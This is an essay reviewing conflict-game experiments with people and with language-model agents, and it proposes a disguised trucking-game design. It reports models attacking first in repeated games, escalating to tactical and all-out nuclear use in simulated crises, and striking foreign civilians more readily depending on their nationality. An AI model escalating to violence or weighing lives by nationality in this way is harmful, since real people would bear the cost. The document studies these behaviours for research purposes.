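People are often more cooperative when they expect to meet again, because they have more to lose from a quarrel. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested a situation in which a longer future should instead make them less cooperative.

Player A offers B a share of a resource worth $1. If B accepts, they divide another dollar in the next period, if there is one. If B refuses, each pays 20 cents and a lottery gives one of them the whole resource for as long as the game lasts. A has a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70 percent chance in every later one. After each period, the game has a 30 percent chance of continuing in one treatment and a 70 percent chance in the other.

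With a 70 percent chance of continuing, the game lasts 3.3 periods on average, and a first-period fight is worth about $2.13 to B. Even if A offers B the entire first dollar, accepting is worth only $1.56, because A will be strong enough in later periods to offer only 24 cents per period. No first offer is therefore large enough to prevent a fight. With a 30 percent chance of continuing, a fight is worth only 80 cents to B, and a first offer of about 73 cents is enough to prevent it.

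Each treatment had 36 students, who played a first set of games against every other participant in their session and then a second set. These are the shares of first-period offers that B rejected in the second set:

| First-period offers | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| At least half | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | 35% | 61% |

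A longer future led to more fighting, especially after generous offers. The evidence is weaker when all offers are included. In the first set of games, the two treatments had almost the same rejection rate, and over both sets the difference was not statistically significant. Tingley thinks players needed experience to see the danger of a shift in power. After the games, players in the longer version said they would require larger first offers, which supports this explanation.

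Tingley's players knew all the payoffs and the odds of winning, so none of these fights came from hidden strength. Only some of them came from the commitment problem. In the short version, a first offer could satisfy both sides, but B still rejected half of the offers. Average first offers in that version were 56 cents in the first set of games and 63 in the second, well below the 73 cents that a calculating B would require. A could have worked out the right offer but usually offered too little, so many of those fights came from miscalculation. In the long version, even 90 cents was too little for B to accept, so the players who accepted were the ones who miscalculated.

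## What language-model agents did in conflict games

Researchers have recently begun to use large language models instead of human players in conflict games. A program gives a model the rules and the history of play, and the model replies with a move. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the trucking game, the preemptive strike game or the crisis game with hidden resolve. The closest match to the human experiments is a repeated game in which two agents can attack each other.

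### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of the same model choose simultaneously between "attack" and "do nothing". If neither attacked, they played another period. The first attack ended the game, and Chupilkin counted it as a war. The game lasted at most ten periods, but the agents did not know how many there would be.

Three other treatments each changed one feature of this baseline. One added a third agent, one told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and one let them post public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, for a total of 320 games. His averages imply these war rates for each model:

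| Games that ended in war | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The treatments moved every model in the same direction, except that messages couldn't improve Sonnet's baseline, which was already perfect. But the models' baselines differed so much that the 65 percent average describes none of them well.

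Adding a third agent raises the war rate partly because one more agent might attack. If two GPT-5 Mini agents go to war 75 percent of the time and decide independently, each attacks half the time. Three such agents would go to war 87.5 percent of the time. The same calculation for all four models gives an average of 71 percent, so about 6 points of the 16-point increase would occur even if each agent behaved the same way. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which never attacked in two-agent games but went to war in 6 of its 20 three-agent games.

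The assumption of independence fits the baseline games well. It implies that both agents would attack in about 26 of the 52 wars, and both did in 27.

Most wars started in period 1, including 51 of 52 in the baseline, 59 of 65 with three agents and 33 of 34 with messages. When the agents knew when the game would end, 60 of 80 wars started in period 1, and the other 20 started after almost seven peaceful periods on average.

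This timing makes it hard to attribute the drop in wars to the messages. Agents saw each other's messages only from the following period on, so they had none to read in period 1, yet wars in that period fell from 51 to 33. The agents must have responded to the existence of a message channel or to the prospect of using it later.

In one of the more inventive messages, a GPT-5 agent proposed that either side should announce an attack one period in advance, which would remove the danger of surprise. Chupilkin thinks such messages helped the agents maintain trust. But pairs that were still at peace after period 1 almost always stayed at peace without messages too, so messages could improve little. In the stag-hunt experiments with people, by contrast, players read the messages before they chose.

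### Fear, greed or a different reading of the rules

A single period of Chupilkin's game, which he calls a security dilemma, is a prisoner's dilemma and not a stag hunt. The prompt ranks attacking a passive opponent as the best outcome, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack and being attacked while passive. The war rate therefore can't show whether agents attacked out of fear or greed. It also isn't comparable with the attack rate of nearly 50 percent among people in the original preemptive strike game, where an attack could not make money.

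Repetition could give the agents a reason to hold back, but the prompt doesn't specify whether they earn something in every period or only once. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If the agents earn points in every period, two peaceful periods earn them 6, more than the 4 from a successful attack that ends the game. If only the final outcome counts, peace is worth 3 points however long it lasts, and a successful attack is worth 4.

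The models seem to have interpreted the rules differently. Sonnet described an attack as giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", while GPT-5 justified attacking in period 1 as a way to avoid the worst payoff. So some of the gap between them may come from ambiguous rules rather than a difference in aggressiveness.

The same ambiguity affects the most striking result, that every game with a known end led to war. Many agents explained their attacks by backward induction. They reasoned that both sides would attack in period 10, when there was no future to protect, so holding back in period 9 would gain nothing, and so on back to period 1. Gemini concluded from this that theory required an attack at the start.

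That reasoning is correct if only the final outcome counts. If agents earn points every period, an agent in period 9 can earn 3 points from one more period of peace and 2 from the war in period 10, for a total of 5, compared with 4 for attacking a passive opponent at once. Two calculating agents could therefore stay at peace until the last period. With other numbers that fit the same ranking, such as a large enough loss from mutual attack, they would again have reason to attack earlier. An agent that knows only the ranking can't determine which case it is in.

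The game also allows almost no escalation. An agent can't threaten, arm or respond to an attack, and nearly all the wars began before either agent had done anything the other could misread. The results are evidence about willingness to attack first, but they provide little evidence about the spiral model.

### What the written reasons show

Each agent also wrote a private explanation of its choice. Chupilkin sorted these explanations by the phrases they contained. In the baseline, 51 percent were about testing cooperation over an unknown number of periods and 28 percent were about precaution or preemption. The share that argued from backward induction rose from 1 percent to 27 percent if the agents knew when the game would end.

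These are percentages of explanations, not games. A peaceful ten-period game produces 20 explanations, while a war in period 1 produces two. Sonnet's 20 peaceful games must have supplied about 60 percent of all the explanations in the baseline, so the most common argument there comes largely from one model repeating it.

The prompt also asked for the action first, then the message, then the reasoning, so an agent that followed this order wrote its explanation after its choice. Chupilkin warns against treating the explanations as a view into the agents' minds. The payoffs give another reason for caution, because an agent that wrote only about avoiding the worst outcome would have made the same choice if it had wanted the best one.

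Asking models for reasons can change their choice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a contest between two fictional nations, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Each model advised the nuclear-armed nation on its last move after nine fixed rounds of rising tension. A launch guaranteed victory, and the other side could not retaliate. The nation therefore had no reason to launch out of fear of attack, but each model was also told in the prompt that the nation's leaders expected to win.

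In one scenario the armed nation was already far ahead and would have won anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of 30 runs with the ordinary English prompt. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all analysis in English, the model launched in 93 percent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to write the analysis in Japanese, it launched in 37 percent.

Requiring an agent to write out its reasoning can therefore change what it decides. The written reasons are still related to the choices. In the ordinary English runs, Sonnet 4.6 launched once in the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 times in the 17 where it didn't. But the model produced the reasons and the choice together, so this doesn't show that the moral language made it less likely to launch.

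### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Chupilkin found that even Sonnet always fought when it knew when the game would end, but this does not seem to hold for prisoner's dilemmas in general. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games with neutral labels and stated payoffs. Ten of the games were games of cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The models usually knew they would play ten rounds.

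| Cooperation in ten-round games | Final round |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% |
| People in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas | 10–20% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and then stopped completely. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. The comparison with people is approximate, because the models' figures include other cooperation games and the Claude and Gemini models in the table played against fixed strategies. Some of those strategies always defected, and Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5 percent of the time after a defection, so its final-round cooperation rate against a cooperative opponent may well be higher than 57 percent.

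Chupilkin's game is a harder test of restraint than Affonso's games, since a single attack by either agent in ten periods counts as a war. When a player defects in Affonso's games, the other player loses one round's earnings, and the players can still recover. Chupilkin's game also uses the word "attack" for the aggressive move.

Results for one model do not reliably predict those for its successor. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, so part of the apparent decline in OpenAI's models may reflect model size.

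There is less evidence on stag hunts, which would be better for detecting fear. Affonso included two, but the main results combine them with other games in a single coordination score. One of those games is matching pennies, in which the players want opposite things, so the score doesn't show how often a model took the risk of cooperating.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) put 15 models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on simple games. In stag hunts, the models varied widely in how often they chose the risky cooperative option, and pairs often failed to coordinate. In prisoner's dilemmas, both models in a pair cooperated 47 percent of the time. Most models moved closer to the game-theoretic prediction when the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs. A bare prompt like Chupilkin's may therefore produce more attacks than a realistic description of the same dispute.

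Some prompts also tell agents what to want, which an experiment might otherwise reveal. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents can each say one word before a stag hunt. All get 10 points if everyone takes the risk, but if anyone plays safe, those who took the risk get nothing. An agent that plays safe gets 3. An agent should take the risk if it is more than 30 percent sure that all three others will, which means about 67 percent confidence in each if they decide independently. The prompt tells every agent that it is "rational" and that its only objective is its own score, so an agent that cares about the group's result would have to ignore its instructions.

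### Crises that can escalate

Simulated crises give agents more options than attack and restraint. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All of them escalated in some form, often through arms races and in rare cases with nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found the same year that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All these models are now obsolete, but later researchers have reused Rivera and colleagues' 14-day wargame.

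In that wargame, the same model plays eight nations, which choose each day from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, looked for simple ways to reduce escalation in the game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each treatment ten times.

| Treatment | Average escalation score |
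|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, high randomness | 6.37 |
| Medium randomness | 3.96 |
| Very low randomness | 3.33 |
| High randomness, agents first write about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 |
| High randomness, agents first write about de-escalation | 2.76 |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent. The summary included a warning that adversaries may see offensive capabilities as threatening, an idea close to the security dilemma.

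Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too narrow to support this. They tested only one model, and it isn't surprising that an agent de-escalates more when told to think about de-escalation. The score also doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. All eight nations received the same calming instruction, so none was in a position to exploit the others' restraint, the danger that the deterrence model emphasizes.

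Some of the escalation may come from the language model that summarizes events for the nations at the end of each day, rather than from the players. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a model with this kind of role can introduce escalation because its wording determines what the players take to be true.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the largest contest between different models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

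| Share of games in which the model reached at least this level | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 14 percent for GPT-5.2 represents two games. In both, it chose an action short of all-out war, and an accident then raised the level. Gemini reached all-out war in one game, and chose it deliberately.

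Payne's data include 268 nuclear threats, signals or attacks with an observable reply. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them, and after 18 percent of those that involved tactical nuclear use or worse. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. This seems to favor the spiral model, although an opponent who stays at the same level neither de-escalates nor feeds a spiral. A comparison with the rate of de-escalation after ordinary military moves would also help, since leaders presumably turned to nuclear threats in games that were already going badly.

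He also argues that credible threats sped up escalation, citing the game in which Claude played itself, which reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. But GPT-5.2's threats were just as credible when it played itself, and that game ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Each model played itself only once, so the difference could come from the models, the scenarios or chance.

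GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Still, a losing leader has an obvious reason to gamble when a deadline is about to make the loss final. This mechanism differs from the backward induction in Chupilkin's game, where neither agent was behind.

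No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that every game produced a winner, so compromise had no obvious reward. Some leaders also had instructions to press their advantage because the opportunity might not come again.

The assigned roles also make it hard to attribute a personality to a model. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it often presented unpredictability as a strategy, but the briefing for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable. One of the quotations Payne uses to illustrate this style comes from Claude, which was playing that leader in a game against itself.

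### One model in three nuclear tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an opponent. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation, and asked the models what a particular state should do. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Eight models answered each version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

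The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The other models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

The models often answered the same prompt differently from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, with agreement ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single run of a simulated crisis is therefore weak evidence about a model, especially since the opponent's moves add more variation.

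How often the models recommended nuclear options depended more on the country they were advising than on added sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike. Averaged across the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea and 10 percent of those to the United States. The added sentences raised the rate most for DeepSeek, by 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the country differences bias, because nuclear doctrines differ and some states do threaten early nuclear use.

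Informal tests of newer models suggest that the victims' nationality can also affect whether a model strikes. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the other side's civilians were American, 21 when they came from a fictional country and 27 when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5. Because the enemy attack was certain, the choice tested how the models weighed lives rather than how readily they suspected an attack.

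GPT-5.2 took part in three of these nuclear tests, with very different results:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one action to a named state | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne | Lead a state against another model over many turns | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against a rival that can't retaliate | 93–100% of answers, depending on language and scenario |

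The first two results differ partly because one is counted per turn and the other per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 percent chance in each turn would add up to about 28 percent over a whole game. The rest of the gap probably comes from the opponents' moves, the deadlines and the goal of winning. In Touchent's test, a launch won the game outright, and the prompt mentioned no civilians.

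League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear powers with AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that the source of AI escalation is still unknown. The results for GPT-5.2 support them, because the model looks cautious or reckless depending on the rules, and no experiment has yet changed those rules one at a time.

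## Which designs carry over to artificial agents

The human experiments offer designs that change one rule at a time, but a rule that affects people may have no effect on a program. A closed gate cost Bolt's driver money, probably annoyed her and may have made her look weak. An artificial agent can lose points, but there is little reason to think it would care about looking weak.

A design carries over if the agent has something to gain or lose under its rules, and if the feature the researcher varies changes what the agent can do or know. The researcher must also be able to rule out explanations that apply only to machines, such as the effect of a prompt's wording. The agent doesn't have to feel what people felt. If agents with gates block each other for reasons unrelated to anger, the experiment still shows that gates lead to conflict between agents, though it is no longer evidence about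 anger.

Learning agents and language-model agents could both play these games. A learning agent starts with no knowledge of the game and, over thousands of rounds, shifts toward whatever has earned it more reward, so it needs a programmed environment and a numerical reward. A language-model agent can play as soon as it is given the rules, but the points may have no value to it, and its training data probably include descriptions of the experiment.

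| Design | What the researcher varies | What the researcher records | What the human result may have depended on | Learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Who can block the road | Earnings, gate closings | Loss of face, annoyance, a running clock | Good fit | Good fit if disguised and played in turns |
| Graded punishment | How much harm each side can do | Number and size of punishments | Anger, fairness, having felt the harm | Good fit, without anger | Usable, but a poor guide to people |
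| Preemptive strike | Whether the other side can attack | Attacks | Fear, a race to press first | Poor fit | Very good fit, with a coin toss for the race |
| Stag hunt | How much trust restraint requires | Restraint | Doubt about a stranger | Tests the training method | Good fit, but a famous game |
| Two-round reassurance | First-round stakes, initial trust | Cooperation, changes in trust | Some players' habitual pessimism | Partial fit | Good fit if types are only payoffs |
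| Crisis bargaining | Cost of backing down, private resolve | Challenges, fights, guesses about resolve | Money, anger at poor offers | Partial fit | Good fit |

### Roads and gates

Researchers have already trained agents on one-lane roads, though without gates. *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021) put a person and a learning agent at opposite ends of a road six squares long, with a lower row where either could pull over. Each lost 1 point per step, gained 30 on arriving and lost 100 in a collision. If one drives straight through and the other pulls over at the right moment, the first needs five steps and the second needs seven. The driver who gives way loses only 2 more points than the other, compared with 100 for a collision. The agent that did best gave some weight to the person's score as well as its own.

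In the trucking game, players who refuse to yield lose time rather than crash. *Bridge*, a game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is similar in that two agents who both enter the bridge get stuck and keep losing points until one leaves. To include the trucking game's threat, a researcher would only have to add an action that closes a gate. Newer road games for language-model agents mostly remove the conflict between players. In *AgentGarten* (2026), neither car succeeds unless both reach their destinations, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives two agents a joint penalty for every turn they take to cross a fragile bridge.

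*The Bamberg Trucking Game* (Nalis, Schütz and Pastukhov, 2018) describes a two-player computer version of the original trucking game. Players earn 25 cents for each box they deliver in three-minute rounds, and the detours are about 50 percent longer than the shared road. The study tested whether players would notice that each truck could carry the other's boxes on its way back, and 27 percent of pairs did. This version measures the ability to find a solution, while the original measures what people do when no such solution exists.

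Making it a test of threat capacity would take more than adding gates and forbidding trucks to carry each other's boxes. Each truck has to drive back for its next box, so after one has waited once, both can drive in the same direction at the same time and never meet again. To prevent this, the program would have to return each truck to its starting point after every delivery. It should also charge for time and lengthen the detour, because a truck that always takes the current detour never loses money and still makes two deliveries in the time three would take by the direct route.

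### Punishment and first strikes

Lawler's players seemed to learn deterrence partly by being punished, which is the only way a learning agent could learn it. Language-model agents are harder to predict. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had groups of four agents contribute to a common pool, with or without the option of paying to fine each other. This option usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, and he reports no significant increase in any. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on fines. These results make the agents poor substitutes for people, but they are a good reason to study punishment between agents for its own sake.

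The preemptive strike game is probably the best of the six for language-model agents. It is short, nobody can make money by attacking, and the one-sided version shows how often an agent attacks when it has nothing to fear. The race to press first has no real counterpart for these agents, since a program can wait for both to answer, as *AgentGarten* does by stopping the clock while they think. If both attack, a coin toss can decide who strikes first, which leaves the average payoffs unchanged but removes the time pressure. Limiting an agent's reasoning time would restrict its calculations without creating urgency.

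A researcher could also tell the agent how likely the other side is to attack, using values from 5 to 50 percent. In the original game, attacking earns more than holding back once that likelihood exceeds about 18 percent. If the agent starts attacking near that point, and the point at which it switches moves when the payoffs change, it is responding to the danger. If it already attacks at 5 percent, protecting its earnings does not explain the attack.

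Bin Tareaf used this method with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing. In one version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so a responder maximizing its points would reject every offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models used that cutoff, and it was the only one trained to reason. All twelve could run on a single consumer graphics card, so stronger models may do much better.

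Learning agents are less informative here because the result depends mostly on their starting behavior. If two of them begin by choosing at random, each faces a 50 percent chance of attack, and both will tend to learn to attack.

### Trust and resolve

Where learners start also affects the outcome in the stag hunt. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) used payoffs of 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for arming against a peaceful opponent and 1 for mutual arming, and varied the payoff for restraint against an armed opponent. Restraint pays only if the opponent is at least 50 percent likely to show restraint when that payoff is 0, and at least 92 percent likely when it is −10. In the second case, learners that begin near 50 percent soon learn that arming pays better. As the risk grew, learners very rarely reached mutual restraint. *Prosocial learning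 agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes the same drift toward the safe choice, as each agent learns to be cautious because the other is.

The designer can reverse this result. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), changing one risk-aversion setting moved pairs of agents from the safe outcome, worth about 20 points to the team, to the cooperative one, worth about 60. Stag hunts are therefore useful for comparing training methods, but not for measuring how fearful learning agents are in general, which depends largely on the designer's choices.

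*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021) offers a partial counterpart to Kydd's small first step. Its learning agents cooperated little with copies of themselves when they started with nothing they could risk, and did better with a small initial allowance. This resembles reassurance, but the payoffs don't let a first move reveal an agent's hidden type.

Language-model agents can play Kydd's full game. The prompt should give each agent its payoffs without calling it an expansionist or a security seeker, because a model might act out the label. Yoder and Haynes's finding about pessimists will be harder to reproduce, since it rests on differences between people. Answers from language models vary far less than people's, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out, so a researcher would have to look for differences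 in pessimism between models.

Crisis bargaining suits language-model agents because they can guess a rival's resolve after each move, as Tingley and Wang's players did, and researchers can check each guess against the true value stored in the software. A learning agent could earn reward for accurate guesses, but only if its designer gives it a way to state them.

### Wording and repeated runs

Changing a prompt can affect a language-model agent as much as changing the rules. Bin Tareaf found that listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. But changes that only presented the same information differently had a significant effect in just 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in content, such as a new persona or a moral framing.

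Evidence on how much a game's presentation affects behavior is also mixed. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends instead of as business raises cooperation by 31 points, though the estimate comes from reconstructed published rates. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the language of the prompt changed models' strategies under identical rules. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that turning a public-goods game into a story about a community project made little difference, but the story version ran only once. The size of the payoffs may matter too, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns that a cooperation rate from one payoff table may not be a stable property of the model.

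Chupilkin defends using a single wording by arguing that there is no population of all possible prompts to sample from, and that a new wording may change the experiment. Both points are true, but they don't justify testing only one wording. A researcher can write several versions in advance, check that the rules are identical, and see whether adding a gate has the same effect in each. That comparison can still be valid if the overall amount of conflict differs between versions.

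*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that a hundred repeated runs of one model are not like answers from a hundred people, because every run uses the same trained network. The runs can give a precise estimate for that model and prompt, but not for language models in general.

Agents that play each other also share a history, so each pair counts as one observation. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and then answer an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted more than those of copies that received the same briefings but had no discussion. Copies that wrote alone for as long showed about three quarters of this extra shift, and the remaining quarter could be chance. An agent that becomes more hostile late in a game may therefore be reacting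 to the length of the transcript as well as to its opponent. As a control, some agents should play an equally long game against a program that always gives way.

### The trucking game in disguise

In a version for language models, two offices could send files in opposite directions over a cable that carries data only one way at a time. Each office also has its own slow backup line. An office earns 60 points for a job, minus 10 for each turn the job takes. Sending a file takes two turns by cable and seven by backup line, so an office earns 40 points if it sends first, 20 if it waits and sends second, and −10 if it uses the backup. These payoffs match those in the earlier trucking example. If both offices use the cable at once, neither file moves until one office withdraws.

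A lock lets its owner close the cable to the other office. Neither office has a lock in the first treatment, only office A has one in the second, and both have one in the third. Each pair does ten jobs without knowing the total in advance. Agents can send messages in all three treatments, because wars in Chupilkin's games became rarer before anyone had read a message.

An owner must announce a closing one turn ahead and say how the other office can avoid it. A coin toss decides whether each lock works. Both agents know about the toss, but only the owner learns the result, so the owner of a broken lock can make a threat but can't carry it out. The other office first replies before it can find out whether the lock works.

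Agents choose when to make threats, and may do so mainly in disputes that are already going badly. In a second set of sessions, a program should therefore play office A and choose at random between saying nothing, making a threat and dropping it, and making a threat and carrying it out. In a fourth condition, the cable fails for equally long, and both sides know it is an accident. Comparing these conditions would separate the effects of the threat, the harm and the intention behind the harm, which the original gates combined.

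Before each move, both agents also state how likely the other is to use the cable, wait, use the backup or close a lock. An agent that closes the cable while expecting the other to wait is taking advantage of the other agent, but if it expects the other to rush in, it may be defending its turn. Payne collected similar forecasts. On his 1,000-point escalation scale, GPT-5.2's opponents acted an average of 43 points more aggressively than it had predicted, and Gemini's acted 55 points less aggressively. Such errors matter because the spiral model requires agents to expect more hostility than there is.

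Asking for forecasts could change the agents' moves. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, an instruction to reason step by step lowered one model's cooperation by 99 points. Half of the sessions should leave the forecasts out.

| Comparison | Result that favors deterrence | Result that favors a spiral |
|---|---|---|
| How often A closes its lock in the first job, if B also has one | Less often than if B has none | More often |
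| A's forecast that B will contest the cable, if B has a lock | Lower | Higher than before, and higher than B's actual rate |
| B's response to a deliberate closing, compared with an accident | Gives way more | Retaliates more |
| The pair's earnings with two locks, compared with one | Higher | Lower |

Lower earnings could also come from greed, as in the original trucking game. The case for a spiral would be much stronger if exaggerated forecasts came before the closings and if deliberate harm provoked more retaliation than accidental harm.

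The researcher should repeat these tests with a story about trucks and at least one other story. In a further version, the backup is as fast as the cable, so nobody gains by fighting over the cable. An agent that still closes its lock in that version is not acting to raise its score.

About 90 pairs per treatment would usually be enough to detect a fall from 50 to 30 percent in the share of pairs with a closing. With 20 pairs, the number of games Chupilkin ran for each model and treatment, the share would have to fall to roughly 10 percent to be detected as reliably. Ten wordings with nine pairs each would be more informative than 90 pairs with one wording, though the analysis would have to allow for differences between wordings.

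### Has the agent only read about the game?

A language model trained on sixty years of papers about these games may reproduce their results without the causes that produced them in people. GPT-5 justified an attack in Chupilkin's game as the "maximin, risk-dominant choice", and Claude described a "classic security dilemma spiral" in Payne's game.

Models sometimes reproduce patterns from the literature even when doing so earns them fewer points. Bin Tareaf changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more. One model always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds, as if defecting at the end still earned more. When rejecting an ultimatum offer earned 40 points, the same model rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its threshold for accepting was close to the usual human one when a rejection earns nothing.

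Disguising a game doesn't always stop models from recognizing it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of simple games such as tic-tac-toe, and models often still named the original, though much less often when the rules were presented as a story. Asking models whether they recognize a game isn't enough either, because in Bin Tareaf's study their answers didn't predict how they played.

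The best reply to the data leakage objection is to test predictions that the literature doesn't supply. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, make this argument about experiments in which groups of agents settle on a shared name. A model may have learned from papers that groups reach agreement, but not which name they will choose. A small committed minority could also overturn the group's choice, which shouldn't happen if the agents were following a script. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that the ultimatum game is more vulnerable to the objection, since most models they asked said that they had relied on the literature.

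In Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game, several models agreed on a name almost immediately, which looked like recall. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of eight models still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. They began with a shared preference but also had to adjust to each other.

By the same reasoning, reproducing Deutsch and Krauss's ranking in the disguised trucking game would mean little. The broken locks and the fast backup line are better tests, because a model can't take their results from the original paper. Payne's games also suggest that knowing the theory doesn't determine what an agent does. Claude recognized a spiral in two of the games, then de-escalated in one and launched a major nuclear escalation in the other.

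The objection is very damaging to the use of language models as substitutes for people. It is less damaging to studies of how the agents themselves behave, since an agent that closes a lock because of something it read has still closed it. It remains uncertain whether the agent would do the same in an unfamiliar dispute, and the changes in story and payoffs are meant to test this.

Learning agents provide a separate check because they aren't trained on text. If gates also reduced their earnings, the effect would not require pride or knowledge of the literature. A simple learning program in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma cooperated 42 percent of the time. The human range is 20 to 50 percent, and none of his twelve language models fell within it. The program and people may still have cooperated for different reasons.
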